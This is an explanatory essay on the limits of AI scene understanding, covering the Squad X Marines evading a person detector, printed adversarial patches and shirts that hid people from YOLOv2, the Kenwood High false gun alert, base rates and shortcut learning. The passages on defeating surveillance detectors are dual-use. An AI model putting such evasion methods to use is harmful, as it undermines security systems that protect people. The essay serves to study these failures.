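# Do AI systems understand the situations they are in? Evidence from the failures of vision and physical-task systems

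## What would it mean for an AI system to understand a situation?

A system understands a situation when it knows what is present, what will follow from it, what the task is for and when its own judgement is unreliable, and still knows these things when details change. AI systems now watch buildings, drive cars and control robots, and many of them have only part of this understanding. For example, a security camera's software might recognise walking people but raise no alert when a cardboard box slides across the yard, because it finds no person in the picture. A guard watching the same screen has probably never seen a box do that either, but would wonder why it was moving and go to look.

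Mistakes like the camera's look absurd to people, who disagree about what they reveal. Some think the software understands nothing about the scenes it processes. Others think it has an ordinary engineering fault that better data or a newer model would fix. The word "understand" is too broad to settle this disagreement, so it helps to separate its meanings.

### Five abilities

The guard's reaction draws on several abilities, and a tester can examine each of them separately:

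1. Recognising what is there. The tester shows the system pictures with known contents and counts the right answers.
2. Predicting physical consequences. Boxes don't slide uphill by themselves, and a person who steps behind a wall still exists. The tester can stop a video and ask what happens next.
3. Grasping the purpose of the task. The guard's orders may mention only people, but the point of the orders is to keep intruders out, so the box is worth reporting. Testing this takes a case where the wording and the purpose come apart.
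4. Noticing that a case is unfamiliar. The tester feeds in something unlike anything in the system's training, and checks whether its confidence drops or whether it asks for help.
5. Staying consistent when irrelevant details change. If a brown box is suspicious, so is a white one. The tester repeats the question, rewords it, recolours the box.

Part of this list is old. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) cite "situation awareness", a concept that Mica Endsley described in 1988 and that was taken up in aviation. It means perceiving the relevant features of the surroundings, interpreting what they mean, and anticipating how they may change. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) applies the same scheme to humanoid robots, which have to register the people and objects around them and predict what those people will do next. The last two abilities on the list need separate attention in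 machines because a neural network will usually return an answer to any input, however strange.

AI safety researchers use the phrase "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge about itself. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) grades this knowledge in five levels, starting with recognising that it is an AI and then telling a test from real use. This is a different ability from the one discussed here, and a model could have a lot of it and still miscount the mugs on a table.

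A system can have some of the five and lack others entirely. The camera software is good at recognition, within limits, but has none of the others. A program that computes the paths of falling bricks predicts physical consequences better than any person but recognises nothing. Meertens and her co-authors therefore want evaluators to draw up a profile for each system, which may be sophisticated on one dimension and minimal on another, instead of asking how aware it is overall. A total score can hide a weakness in one ability. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated a battery of 19,535 test items by the abilities each one demands. Every item required language, but fewer than half required object permanence (the knowledge that things go on existing out of sight), so a system could score respectably overall and still be poor at object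 permanence.

Not every job requires the full set, either. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment with a swarm of warehouse robots that varied whether the robots had a box's exact location or only the quarter of the floor it was in, and whether they could diagnose their own faults or only detect them. The combination that gave the robots the most information was not the most efficient. Similarly, the camera system in the yard may not need to understand why boxes move if the person watching the screen does.

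### How the systems work

The camera runs a detector, a model that marks objects of fixed kinds in an image. To build one, engineers collect training data, which consists of thousands of pictures in which people have outlined and named the objects. They then adjust the numbers inside a neural network, a little at a time, until its outlines and names match the human ones. In use, the detector gives each region that might contain an object a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system raises an alert only when a score passes a threshold.

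Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.5. A walking man scores 0.93 as a person and the moving box scores 0.08, so only the man sets off the alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would catch the box, but also many coats and shadows. The score roughly measures how much a region of the image resembles the training pictures labeled "person", and it doesn't take into account that boxes normally stay still.

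A crawling intruder is new to a detector trained only on pictures of people walking upright. Researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is used. Some shift is nearly unavoidable, since nobody can photograph every situation in advance. How much damage it does depends on what the network learned from the pictures. It may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails elsewhere.

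Robots have to act as well as look. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects, and use that feedback to adapt their policy. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses the next action based on what the agent currently observes. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the policy changes to increase a number called the reward. The designer picks the reward to stand in for what they want, and the agent has no other access to what that is.

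*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a toy example of distributional shift. An agent crosses a grid to reach a target without hitting obstacles. It receives −0.0001 for each move, −10 for hitting an obstacle and +10 for reaching the target. After training, the agent may start from the right side of the grid instead of the bottom, or the obstacles, previously still, may move one cell at every step. The rewards can also change, to −0.1, −1 and +1. This shift is the easiest to underrate because the agent's view of the grid stays the same. Under the original rewards, a detour of 100 extra moves reduces the total reward by 0.01, while a collision reduces it by 10. Under the new rewards, the same detour reduces it by 10, ten times the reward for reaching the target, while a collision reduces it by only 1, as much as ten moves.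 A policy trained to keep a safe distance from every obstacle would now perform badly.

Trial and error with a real robot is slow and breaks things, so much of the training happens in a physics simulator, which is software that computes approximate motion and contact in small time steps. At each step the program adds up the forces on every body, updates the velocities, moves everything a short distance, and checks whether any two bodies overlap. These steps introduce errors. A ball falling at 10 metres per second travels 5 centimetres in a step of 5 milliseconds, so it may be just above the floor at one check and 3 centimetres inside it at the next. The software then has to push the ball out by a rule that the programmer chose and that real floors don't follow. For most purposes the difference is too small to matter, but a policy trained this way learns its physics entirely from the program,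 including its errors.

The systems described so far are narrow, in that each was trained for one task and has no other knowledge to draw on. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of a pedestrian detector, which can tell a pedestrian from a street sign but shouldn't be expected to know what the sign says. Human drivers can't separate detecting pedestrians from the rest of what they know, and they use all their knowledge of people and streets when they look for pedestrians.

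A multimodal model is closer to the driver in this respect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses the term for models that work with several types of data, often including text, images, video, audio and robotic actions. Typically the software cuts an image into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and feeds these lists into the same network that processes words. The network can then, at least in principle, apply what it learned from text about burglars, boxes and practical jokes to a picture of a moving box. If asked why the box might be moving, such a model can give a sensible answer. When a multimodal model ignores the box, it may well have had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it, whereas a person detector never had that knowledge.

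### Performance and competence

Linguists describe that gap as the difference between competence and performance. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Noam Chomsky (1965) defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the actual use of the language in concrete situations. People make false starts, change their plans mid-sentence, get distracted and run out of memory, but none of this shows that they don't know the grammar. A linguist who treated every slip as evidence of what speakers know would get the grammar wrong.

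Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, using an example from child psychology. Babies seem to expect unsupported objects to fall. When experimenters show them a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, they stare at it measurably longer than at an object resting on a surface. Yet babies also drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, and someone who saw only that could conclude that they don't know the toys will fall. Their poor control of their hands seems to hide what they know.

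Something similar happens with image classifiers, which pick one label for a whole picture. Certain patterns of bars and swirls look meaningless to people, yet a classifier confidently labels one of them a crossword puzzle. That seems damning until one remembers that the classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels and has no way to answer "grey bars on a swirly background". Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, offering them "crossword puzzle" next to labels drawn at random from the list, and people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. (Better than chance is a modest result. It shows that the label is less arbitrary than it looked, and leaves open whether the classifier and the people arrived at it in the same way.)

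Poor instructions can also cause failures. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a comparison in which people beat language models at handling deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen first gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. Computing time also matters. In another of their examples, an experimental model had to decide what was too big when someone putting glow sticks into jars needed larger jars. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of internal processing, but favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds.

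Sometimes the answer key is wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people sample questions from nine well-known AI tests of common sense and social reasoning. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time. A model marked wrong on one of these questions may have given the answer most people would give.

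There is an obvious danger in all this, which is that every failure gets an excuse. What keeps the distinction honest is that each excuse makes a prediction: remove the obstacle, and the failure should go away. Sometimes it doesn't. Psychologists suspected that chimpanzees fail to learn speech only because their vocal tracts are wrong for it, so a research project brought up a chimpanzee named Nim with sign language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases and never acquired the syntax. Firestone puts one machine failure in the same class. In a 2018 study, nine image networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when the question was whether two shapes were the same. There were only two possible answers, the pictures were very simple, and ducklings manage comparable tasks. On one of these problems people needed six examples, and the best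 network was no better than chance after a million. It's hard to find an excuse for that. (The finding is about networks of that design and date, and carries no verdict on models built since.)

Success can also be misleading. A student who cheats can perform well without being competent, and so can a program that has stored the answers. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a giant lookup table of memorised sums with a network that has learned a general method of adding. The table fails on any sum it doesn't contain. They argue that the network is competent, even if no human adds the way it does, because competence depends on how far the method generalises. Researchers can therefore check a doubtful success by varying the task, for example with new numbers, lighting or camera angles. This is why Meertens and colleagues insist on a battery of tasks rather than any single measure.

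For someone who depends on the system, though, performance may be all that matters. If a car hits a cyclist, it doesn't help the cyclist that the car could have recognised them with a better prompt or another second of computing. Engineers can use competence to decide whether to change the test conditions or the model, and everyone else can use it to judge what to expect from the next version.

### What an anecdote can prove

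Much of the public evidence on absurd AI failures consists of single stories. A well-documented story proves that a failure can happen, but it doesn't show how often, because people rarely report the times the system worked. If a model errs on one easy question in a million, and a million people each ask it ten easy questions a day, it will make about ten absurd mistakes a day, enough for a steady supply of screenshots on social media. A model that errs on one easy question in ten would produce the same kind of screenshots, so a reader who saw only those could not tell which model was more reliable.

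The stories also reach the public because they are striking. The making of one recent test shows this selection at work, in the open. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, started from widely shared posts about elementary AI errors and then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if reviewers agreed that it had "Shock Value", meaning that a failure would look logically absurd. That is a sensible way to find weak spots, and because the team then ran 18 models repeatedly on the same questions, it yields real failure rates for those questions. They are not failure rates for easy questions in general. (Demonstration videos of robots go through a similar filter, pointing the other way.)

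Anecdotes about AI failures also go out of date. The defence writer Paul Scharre, who warns against "mistaking performance for competence", describes how US Marines reached an experimental person detector without being detected, two of them by hiding under a cardboard box. But he told Task & Purpose, for its article *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023, let alone later.

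An anecdote about a failure deserves more weight if someone can cause that failure at will. A mistake that occurs once in a million cases may be tolerable when nobody is trying to fool the system. But an intruder who knows a trick that works will use it every time, so the failure rate on ordinary days is then a poor measure of how well the system protects a building.

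## Why do AI security cameras miss disguised people and flag harmless objects?

The Marines who beat the experimental person detector found tricks of that kind in a single day. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing the detector under a programme called Squad X to warn infantry squads when people approached. For six days, a group of Marines walked around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh day, its robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and the Marines played a game in which anyone who touched the robot before the software detected them would win.

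Eight Marines tried, and the software detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two crept up under a cardboard box, and "you could hear them giggling the whole time", as Phil Root of DARPA remembered it. One walked up behind a stripped fir tree, grinning. (The articles in Task & Purpose and in Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) leave out how the other three managed it.)

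The story comes only from Root, who managed Squad X and told it to Paul Scharre. Scharre published it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and the journalists took it from the book. DARPA has published no technical report on the test, so outsiders don't know which detector the engineers used, where they set its threshold, how many false alarms it raised, or how often it caught Marines who simply walked up to it. That last figure would be the most useful, because a detector that didn't work at all would also have scored zero out of eight. Scharre's account does imply that the detector could recognise a person walking.

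The date is uncertain too. DARPA (2018) announced a second Squad X experiment for early 2019, and DARPA (2019) named Root as the programme's manager, so the game probably took place around then or somewhat earlier. A DARPA spokesperson who hadn't read the book told Business Insider that the episode looked like an early prototype test. The spokesperson said that in the next experiment the team's detection "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment", but gave no figures. The reply is consistent with Scharre's warning against judging later systems by this one.

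### Three disguises

Scharre explains that the engineers had trained the software on walking humans, and the Marines did something else. This is correct but incomplete, because the box, the tree and the somersaults defeat a detector in different ways and need different fixes.

The somersaulting Marines were in full view. In six days of training pictures, people probably stood out from the background by their upright outline, with a head on top and two legs swinging below. A man in mid-roll lacks that outline because his boots are where his head should be. Root knew about this difficulty. He told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, whereas a walking human looks different from a standing one. Adding a week of pictures of Marines rolling, crawling and turning cartwheels would probably fix the problem, because the system would then have learned that people move in these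 ways too.

Only the boots and perhaps a bit of the face of the Marine with the fir tree were visible to the camera, along with a lot of foliage. Training lowers a detector's score for everything that nobody has outlined as a person, and outdoors much of that is trees. The branches may therefore have both hidden him and counted as evidence that this part of the picture was background. More training pictures would also help here, since a detector can learn to find people from a visible arm or foot, but they would help less if the branches covered those too.

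That remedy would not work for the box, because the region contains almost nothing except cardboard. A guard would infer from the movement that somebody was inside, but a detector has no step for making that inference. Many detectors also process each picture separately, and any single picture of the game would have shown only a box on the ground. Engineers could add pictures of moving boxes to the training set with the label "person", but the system would still miss someone hiding in a wheelie bin.

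The length of the approach also suggests that the detector's misses were related from one picture to the next. At a metre per second, 300 metres takes five minutes, so a camera that takes ten pictures a second would record a somersaulting Marine 3,000 times. If each picture gave the detector an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring him above the threshold, the chance of missing him every time would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, and the chance of missing both somersaulting Marines would be about 0.25%. Either the chance per picture was even smaller or, more likely, whatever made one picture of a rolling man score low also made the next one score low. Adding a second camera with the same software would have done little good.

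The Marines had an advantage over an ordinary burglar because they had supplied the training data themselves and knew that it showed a lot of walking and nothing else.

### Printed patterns that hide people

A box hides the person from the camera, but researchers have also defeated detectors with the person in plain sight, by adding something to the picture. An input designed to make a model err is called an adversarial example, and it often relies on a change that would not mislead a person.

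Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a colourful square, about 40 centimetres across, for a person to hold in front of the body. They tailored its pattern to fool YOLOv2, a popular object detector at the time. The most effective version lowered the detector's score for whether that part of the picture contained any object at all. When they digitally inserted the pattern into photographs of people, YOLOv2 found only about 26% of the people it had found in the original photographs. With a square of random noise in the same place, it still found 87%. Most of the drop therefore came from the particular pattern rather than from covering part of the torso.

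Clothing is harder to use than cardboard for hiding from a detector because fabric folds and stretches. *Adversarial T-shirt!* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a shirt pattern designed to allow for the folds. The pattern hid people from the YOLOv2 detector 74% of the time in digital tests and 57% of the time when real people wore the shirt in front of a camera. The best earlier method worked 18% of the time.

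The shirt hides its wearer in 57% of pictures, but the detector finds the wearer in the other 43%, so a system that raises the alarm after one detection would probably do so within a second. By that standard the Marines did better with their box, although nobody has tried the two tricks on the same detector. The shirt is more useful against a system that requires, say, five detections in a row before an alert, as some owners do to reduce false alarms. If the pictures were independent, any given run of five would trigger an alert with a probability of 0.43 to the power of 5, or about 1.5%.

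These percentages are for YOLOv2, a detector from 2016, and can't be used to predict how well an attacker could hide from a recent camera. The attacker would have to fit a new pattern to that camera's detector or a closely related one, because a pattern that works on one detector usually works less well on another. Thys and his co-authors found that theirs transferred poorly to a detector with a different design. The percentages do show that a detector can miss a person whom any human would see at once, because it relies on cues that happened to work in training.

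### The alert at Kenwood High School

Detectors also report objects that aren't there. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use software called Omnilert Gun Detect to search their security camera footage for firearms. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home.

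According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the software issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a county police official had examined and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

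The account of what happened next comes mainly from the lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed a year later, as retold in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). According to the complaint, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They ordered the four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer commented, "It's the Omnilert."

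The local news outlet The Banner reported that Maryland's inspector general for education concluded the software had raised the false alert because of the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not because of the bag itself. The hand was near the hip and held something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, at a slight angle. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, adds that the object reflected light, and a company spokesperson also blamed the way the bag was lit.

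A person holding a pistol might also have a hand near the hip with something shiny sticking out of it. From across a car park, a pistol may be only a few dark dots, so a detector that ignored the hand would probably miss more real guns. The hand was a reasonable cue, but it was misleading here. People would have had other cues to weigh against it. Practice had just ended, the boys were sitting around talking, and Allen was presumably raising the object to his mouth now and then.

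In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Scharre said that whether a person is holding a rifle or a rake is a question of fact, and that AI trained on good data could probably answer it better than people can. Whether that person is a legitimate target depends on what they have been doing and what is happening around them, and he expects humans to keep making that judgement for some time. The Kenwood alert was an error of fact, since nobody needed to judge Allen's intentions to see that he had no gun. But when the picture is poor, knowing what is happening around someone also helps to identify what they are holding, so the two questions are less separate than Scharre's example suggests.

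The students' lawyers say that the software reported a 90% probability of a gun (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026). If so, a principal would naturally misread the figure to mean that nine in ten such alerts turn out to be guns. Matthews reports from the inspector general's findings that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. Unless most of the others had far lower scores, the 90% measured how closely the object resembled a gun, and the actual chance that it was one was small.

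The inspector general had also received complaints that the software targets students of colour, and found no evidence of bias. According to The Banner, the reasoning was that the software doesn't consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doesn't accept this, and also wonders whether the principal would have alerted the authorities about white boys. His doubt about the software has some merit, because a detector that receives no information about race can still make more mistakes about one group than another. For example, it might separate a dark object from a dark hand less well in bad light. Counting false alerts by group would show whether the software is biased in this way, which can't be determined from a description of what it looks for.

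### How a cancelled alert brought the police

By 7:06, people had corrected the software's error, and it had caused no harm. The armed response resulted from how the correction was communicated. Five people in the school system and ten in the police department received the Kenwood notification. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing that message only after speaking with the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

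Under the district's rules, principals receive these notifications only for their information and should take any concerns to the central safety staff. The principal tried to contact that staff. The inspector general couldn't confirm how well the district had taught these rules, because the district had kept no attendance records for the training. Once the police are involved, the district loses control over the notifications, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in the Omnilert app instead of in text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year, and the district accepted these recommendations.

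In their lawyers' account, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students also allege that Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image first and passed it on, and that the principal later sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active. Their suit, filed on 17 November 2026, accuses the police of unlawful stops and searches, school officials of inadequate procedures and Omnilert of negligence. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have proper procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. No court has yet tested these allegations.

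Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. If the software's job is to pick out images that people should check, then occasionally flagging a bag of crisps is acceptable, and the district's reviewers dealt with this one in two minutes. But this defence works only if everyone who sees an alert treats it as a request to check an image, and the principal and the precinct treated this alert as a report of a gun.

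Either a better detector or a cancellation that replaced the original alert on every phone would have prevented the incident, and the cancellation would surely be cheaper. The detector still matters because each false alert gives the people handling it another chance to make a mistake. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert raised another alert in the same district, at Parkville High School, and a search found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database.

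### A weapons detector without a camera

False alerts can have causes other than poor pictures. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania helped test Wi-AI, a weapons detector that uses no cameras. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software looks for the kind of disturbance a concealed weapon causes. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs.

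The school had hoped for an accuracy of 95%, enough to make Wi-AI its main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," the superintendent said. The school switched the system off and kept its older walk-through detector. CurvePoint, the company that makes Wi-AI, blamed conditions in the building and said that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational deployment. The second point is fair, because the trial exposed the problem before the school made Wi-AI its main system, and no police came.

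Hempfield doesn't add to the evidence about machine vision, because the system there used radio waves. A metal bottle and a pistol may disturb those waves in much the same way, and if the signal doesn't contain the difference, software can't tell them apart, however much it understands. At Kenwood, the image did contain the information needed, since people who looked at it saw that it showed no gun.

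Even a system that met the 95% target could raise many false alarms. If the target means that the system wrongly flags 5% of unarmed people, it would flag 75 students each morning at a school where 1,500 arrive.

### One threshold, two errors

Omnilert has also been sued over the opposite failure, a gun that its system allegedly missed. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student, at Antioch High School in Nashville. According to Matthews, a student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, alleging that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. The student also alleges that Omnilert had not adequately disclosed how much detection depends on the camera's position, the light, the distance and how much of the gun is visible. No court has established these allegations either.

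Such systems do find real guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district whose AI detection system identified six real firearms. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman, said that the schools and police had shown him examples of Omnilert helping to prevent bad outcomes. Finding six guns is a real benefit, and perhaps a large one, but weighing it also requires knowing how many guns the system missed and how many harmless objects it flagged.

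A gun detector raises an alert when an object's score passes a threshold, so the choice of threshold affects both missed guns and false alerts. No threshold avoids both errors, because the scores of guns and harmless objects overlap. A half-hidden pistol in bad light, for example, can score lower than a crisp bag seen at an angle that makes it look like a gun. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more guns, and lowering it does the reverse.

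How bad this is depends on how rare guns are. Take a district with 7,000 cameras, roughly the number that Baltimore County gives (the inspector general counted 9,500). Assume that each camera produces one false alert in 1,000 days. That sounds excellent, and it is: a camera that supplies one picture a second, day and night, would take 86 million pictures between mistakes. But 7,000 cameras then produce seven false alerts a day, or 2,555 a year. Assume also that people carry a gun in view of a camera five times a year, and that the detector catches four of the five. The share of alerts that are real is

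guns caught ÷ (guns caught + false alerts) = 4 ÷ (4 + 2,555) ≈ 0.16%,

or about one alert in 640. Statisticians call this a base-rate effect. Almost every alert is false even though the detector hardly ever makes a mistake, because it has so many more occasions to be wrong about a harmless object than to be right about a gun.

The assumptions are invented, but the result is close to the real case. Seven alerts a day make about 5,100 in two years, and staff in Baltimore County have received thousands since 2023, of which fewer than 1% required a call to the police. That low percentage therefore doesn't prove by itself that the software is bad. Not all the other alerts were mistakes, either, since some showed replica weapons or objects that merited a closer look. The students' lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives without making this distinction.

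Omnilert's monitoring service filters out 96% of the objects the software flags before the district sees them, Matthews reports. If fewer than 1% of the remaining 4% warrant a police response, then fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags do. Since the district received thousands of alerts, the company's reviewers must have received at least tens of thousands. They have to stay alert for something they will almost never see, which may partly explain why (if the students are right) they let the Doritos through.

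The obvious way to reduce false alerts is to raise the threshold. The table continues the example with three threshold settings. The false-alert rates and the share of guns caught are again assumptions, chosen to illustrate the trade-off between false alerts and missed guns.

| Threshold | False alerts per day | False alerts per year | Visible guns caught per year, out of 5 | False alerts per gun caught |
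|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 25,550 | 4.75 | about 5,400 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2,555 | 4 | about 640 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 256 | 2.5 | about 100 |

Raising the alert threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the district's false alerts by about 2,300 a year, but the system misses 1.5 more guns a year. Even at 0.9, there are a hundred false alerts for every real one. The table includes only visible guns, and a camera can't detect a pistol that stays in a backpack, whatever the threshold.

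Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what happens after a false alert. If reviewers always cancel it in two minutes, as they did at Kenwood, 2,300 false alerts take up about 77 hours of work, and hardly anyone would give up a gun detection to save two weeks of staff time. But suppose that one false alert in a thousand brings armed police even though reviewers cancelled it. This would happen every two weeks at a threshold of 0.5, two or three times a year at 0.7, and about once in four years at 0.9. The best threshold therefore depends on how reliably people handle false alerts, and a district that repairs its cancellation procedure can use a more sensitive detector.

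Changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. Reducing both requires a wider gap between the scores for guns and the scores for harmless objects. Widening that gap takes sharper pictures, more training examples of hands holding phones and snacks, or a model that can use the rest of the scene.

The Squad X game had the opposite base rate, because eight intruders were certain to come. A false alarm would only have made someone look at a traffic circle, so the engineers could have set the detection threshold very low. That might have caught the somersaulting Marines, who still looked a little like people. It would have helped detect the cardboard box only if the system rated the box as more like a person than the road under it.

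## How can an image classifier be right for the wrong reasons?

An image classifier is right for the wrong reasons when it finds the correct label by a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany that label in the training pictures. The Squad X detector probably relied on such a cue, the upright outline of a person, which is missing when someone somersaults. As long as new pictures resemble the training pictures, the classifier's answers look like those of one that recognises the object itself.

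Training allows shortcuts because it checks only whether the network's label is correct, not which part of the picture led to it. If the cows in the training pictures are on grass, a network that recognises them by the grass does as well in training as one that recognises them by their heads and legs.

### Cows on grass

Suppose an engineer wants to tell cows from camels and collects 1,000 pictures of each. 95% of the cows stand on grass and the rest on sand, while 95% of the camels stand on sand and the rest on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" ignores the animals but gets 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures right, or 95%. It will also score about 95% on the test pictures, because engineers usually set aside a random part of the same collection for testing. But it will mislabel every cow pictured on a sandy beach.

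A rule based on the animal's shape would do much better on the beach. But if it is right on only 93% of the test set, because some animals are far away or half hidden, anyone comparing the two rules on that set would choose the grass rule.

A real network can use both cues, and training on pictures in which they conflict pushes it somewhat towards using the animal's shape. Even so, the best way to combine the cues can be to follow the background. The training pictures taken on sand include 950 camels, and the shape rule mistakes 7% of them, about 67, for cows. They also include 50 cows, of which the shape rule recognises about 47. An animal on sand that the shape rule labels a cow is therefore a camel in 67 cases out of 114, so "camel" is the better guess. A network that always made the better guess would get all the beach cows wrong, just as the grass rule does. If the shape rule were right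 99.9% of the time, the same sum would give 1 camel and 50 cows, and the better guess would be "cow". The harm a shortcut does therefore depends partly on how well the network recognises the object.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network that might label a green hillside without any animals as a "herd of grazing sheep". Another network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the individual hospitals, for example by a metal token that appeared in the scans, and to guess from how common pneumonia was at each. Animals also take shortcuts. Rats barely see colour, but in one experiment they seemed to tell apart subtly different colours on the walls of a maze because they could smell the paint.

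### Experiments from 2018 and 2019

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial image-tagging service a picture of a cow on an alpine pasture, and it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

To measure the effect, Beery and her co-authors used camera traps, which biologists fix in one place and which take pictures when an animal sets them off. The background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the scene. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 locations in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on ten of the locations. They then tested it on pictures taken at those ten locations on other days, and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region with the same species. The classifier mislabelled 19% of the animals at the familiar locations and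 41% at the new ones.

Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the classifier's error rate to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones. The remaining gap suggests that the background didn't cause all of the original difference. But cropped pictures still include some background, and the cameras also differed in type and lighting, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap each of these causes. *WildIng* (2026) describes a more recent attempt at the problem, a model designed to cope with changes of region and tested partly on Beery's pictures.

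A shortcut can also be part of the object. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed each picture to people for 0.3 seconds and gave it to four standard networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a popular network at the time.

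The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs that a program had repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer gave any information about the object. The share of shape answers rose to 81%, which suggests that the preference for texture came largely from the training pictures, not the network's design. But the retrained network labelled only 60% of ordinary photographs correctly, down from 76%, because texture is a useful cue in them. Training on both kinds of picture, and finishing with the ordinary ones, raised accuracy to 77%.

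In 2019 Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet, a test designed to remove the usual cues. Online workers used a phone app to photograph household objects in varied rooms, at odd angles and in unusual positions. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes the test as having 50,000 pictures in 313 categories, 113 of them also in ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers. On the shared categories, leading classifiers did about 40–45% worse than on ImageNet.

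*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) raises an objection to this figure. Many of the photographs show several objects in a cluttered room, and a classifier that must give one label for the whole picture may name a different object from the one the photographer intended. A later analysis by Borji, summarised in *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), found that much of the drop disappears when the classifier sees only the object. Strange backgrounds may have misled the classifiers, or the classifiers may simply have labelled another object in the picture. Cropping removes both the background and the other objects, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right.

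Some useful cues are invisible to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied adversarial examples in which the change is too small for a person to notice but makes a classifier mistake, say, a dog for a cat. They labelled each altered picture as the thing it was mistaken for, then trained a new network on these pictures. To a person, the labels look wrong. Yet the new network recognised unaltered cats far more often than chance, so the faint patterns that fooled the first classifier must also occur in real pictures of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because they predict the label well but a tiny change can reverse them.

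Whether these are the wrong reasons is debatable. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that the patterns are reliable guides to real pictures, and that people may miss them only because human eyesight isn't sharp enough. A classifier for sorting holiday photographs can use them without any harm. They are a bad basis for a security camera, because an intruder can print them on a shirt. (The explanation itself has a rival: *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes the errors to superposition, the storing of more features than a network has neurons for.)

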